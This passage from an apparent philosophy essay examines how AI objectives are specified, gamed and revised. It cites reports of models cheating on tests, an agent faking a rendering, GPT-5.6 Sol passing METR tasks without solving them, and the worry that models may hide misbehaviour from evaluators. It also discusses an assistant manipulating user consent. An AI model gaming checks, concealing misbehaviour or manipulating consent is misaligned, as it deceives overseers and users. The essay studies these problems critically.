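The designers may not have had any intention about which method the model should use. Suppose a model is told to produce a faster program and finds one that someone has already published online. If the instructions don't mention the internet, one designer may call this cheating and another may call it good engineering. Like the officials with the toy car, they have to decide what they want, because they have no earlier intention to consult. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* mentions an agent that uses an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. This might be a sensible shortcut if the client only wants a picture for a brochure, but it is fraud if he needs an accurate picture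 of a building he is about to construct.

CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, puts the probability of cheating at 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 per cent for Grok. Such figures can be accurate and useful once the testers have decided what to count. But a list of forbidden actions will miss new tricks and may flag some innocent behaviour. If developers train models to score well on the list, the models may avoid the listed actions and cheat in other ways.

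For some work, nobody has a checking program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in a later study METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of them useful. Using human judges avoids having to define "useful" in advance, but only because the judges already know what they need an evaluation for.

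### "Good" in its ordinary sense

If a factual objective leaves out what we care about, we could state the objective in the words we ordinarily use, such as "good". A customer who orders groceries online can ask for tomatoes with at least five days left before their use-by date, or she can ask for good tomatoes. A grocer who wants to get rid of his worst stock can satisfy the first request with hard, green tomatoes. If he sends them when she asked for good tomatoes, he has not done what she asked.

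LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that we cannot reliably align an agent's values with our own without language. He compares the problem to those between a customer and a grocer, or shareholders and a chief executive, where one party acts for another. In his view, such problems arise mainly because one side has information the other lacks. The more complicated the information, the richer the means of communication has to be, and no other means is as rich as human language.

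This is a good argument against relying on a bare number, but it is weaker as a general account of misalignment, since the dishonest grocer may know exactly what his customer wants and not care. LaCroix claims only that language is necessary, so he can accept that it isn't enough.

Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants the model to have, but does not define "good". It uses words like "good", "wise" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct theory of metaethics gives them. It also accepts that ordinary moral talk may be indeterminate, dependent on culture or confused, and does not try to settle the matter.

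Leaving "good" undefined is a sensible way to avoid Moore's problem. If Anthropic had defined it as "what most users approve of", a reader could still ask whether what most users approve of is good, but the definition would have made it harder for Claude to ask. Leaving the word undefined also avoids committing to naturalism, non-naturalism or expressivism. The constitution explains that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate than judgement, but can lead to bad results in unforeseen cases. It therefore relies mostly on judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Schauer's argument supports this mixture, since a firm rule is most useful where a mistaken exception would be disastrous.

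Spizzirri objects that evaluative language does not tell a system what to do when values conflict. "Be helpful and harmless", he writes, "is a statement of the conflict" rather than a resolution of it. He is right about that phrase, and a longer document can reduce the problem but not remove it. But people face the same problem. A doctor who must be both honest and kind to a dying patient has no formula for combining the two, and she can still do it well or badly. The lack of a formula would be a decisive objection only if we needed to calculate the answer.

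Heylighen thinks that language models absorb people's values, including ones that people could never have stated, because they learn from what people have written. Such a model can probably apply words like "cruel" to new cases much as we do. McDowell's outsider could not do this because she was working from a neutral description, whereas the model has learned from how people use the word. But human writing also contains the values of cruel people, and a model could predict what we would call cruel without avoiding cruelty, as a skilled torturer can.

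### The objection that the training signal is still a fact

Training a model to follow written principles requires a signal. In one common method, a person or another model reads two answers and judges which fits the principles better. The training procedure then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. It has access only to a record of which answer the judge preferred, not to whether that answer is good. Spizzirri concludes that the signal remains descriptive even when the principles are normative.

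If the judge scoring a model's answers misses a confident false claim, the model can score as well by bluffing as by knowing the answer. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, accuracy the judge cannot check is an attribute the objective omits. Writing "honest" in a specification does not help by itself if the judge rewards something else.

However, it doesn't follow that a model trained this way can learn only to please the judge. Hume's Law is about what premises entail, while training is a causal process. Children also learn what "cruel" means from facts, such as a parent's frown or the sound of a word, and some of them come to care about cruelty itself. They need not have deduced an "ought" from the frown. A pupil who gets high marks for good essays might learn to write well, or he might learn what his teacher likes. Either could explain all his marks so far, just as both plus and quus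 fitted the woman's past sums.

Cases where pleasing the judge and doing well require different things could help show which of the two a model aims at. In some of METR's tests, a model could pass without solving the task, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did so. This is good evidence that its training had not made it care reliably about solving the task as the designers intended, but it is not evidence that no training could.

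A model that passes will be harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model and a model that hides its misbehaviour could produce the same test record. METR thinks telling them apart would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an outside test before release does not provide.

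### Keeping the objective open to revision

Another remedy is to let people change the objective as they see its effects. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off. The new objective should mention the attributes where, at that point, a small increase adds the most value for the resources it uses.

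The literature course starts with two hours of practice and eight of discussion. At that point, a little more practice is worth about twice as much as the discussion it replaces, so the funders should reward practice. At five hours each, a little more of either is worth the same, so the funders should stop rewarding further practice. This makes the course as good as it can be, even though the objective doesn't mention discussion.

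The guarantee also assumes that the robot destroys nothing unless doing so helps its objective, since otherwise it could do great damage before anyone reacted. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and it must not interfere with her ability to correct it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute as it was. This would prevent the damage, but in the school it would also prevent any improvement, because the only way to add an hour of practice is to take one from discussion.

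Revision is central to Spizzirri's account. He thinks specifications become dangerous when people close them, meaning that they stop revising them in response to what the specifications govern. A closed specification may be adequate for a simple tool that people supervise, but he thinks any fixed specification will eventually stop fitting a system that acts on its own and changes the world around it. His example is an assistant that must get its users' consent before taking important actions. When its designers wrote this requirement, consent meant explicit approval. Later the assistant becomes so good at winning trust that users approve things they would otherwise have refused, and Spizzirri says the concept of consent has then split in two.

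I doubt the concept has changed, since people objected to manipulated consent long before computers. "Explicit approval" was a factual specification of consent, and it worked well enough while approval was hard to manipulate. The example therefore supports keeping the word "consent" in the objective, so that somebody can notice when approval is no longer a good test of it.

An objective can change for the worse, so being open to change is not enough either. If the school revised its targets each year to match whatever its teachers were already doing, the specification would change with their behaviour, but nobody would be correcting it. A revision is a correction only if it brings the objective closer to its purpose, and the person revising it can't tell whether it does without knowing that purpose.

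In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person's values never change, so she can always tell that the course is getting worse. But a real school might spend fifteen years hiring and promoting teachers for their exam results. Eventually, most of the staff would themselves have studied literature through practice papers. They could bring back the discussions, but they might not see any reason to.
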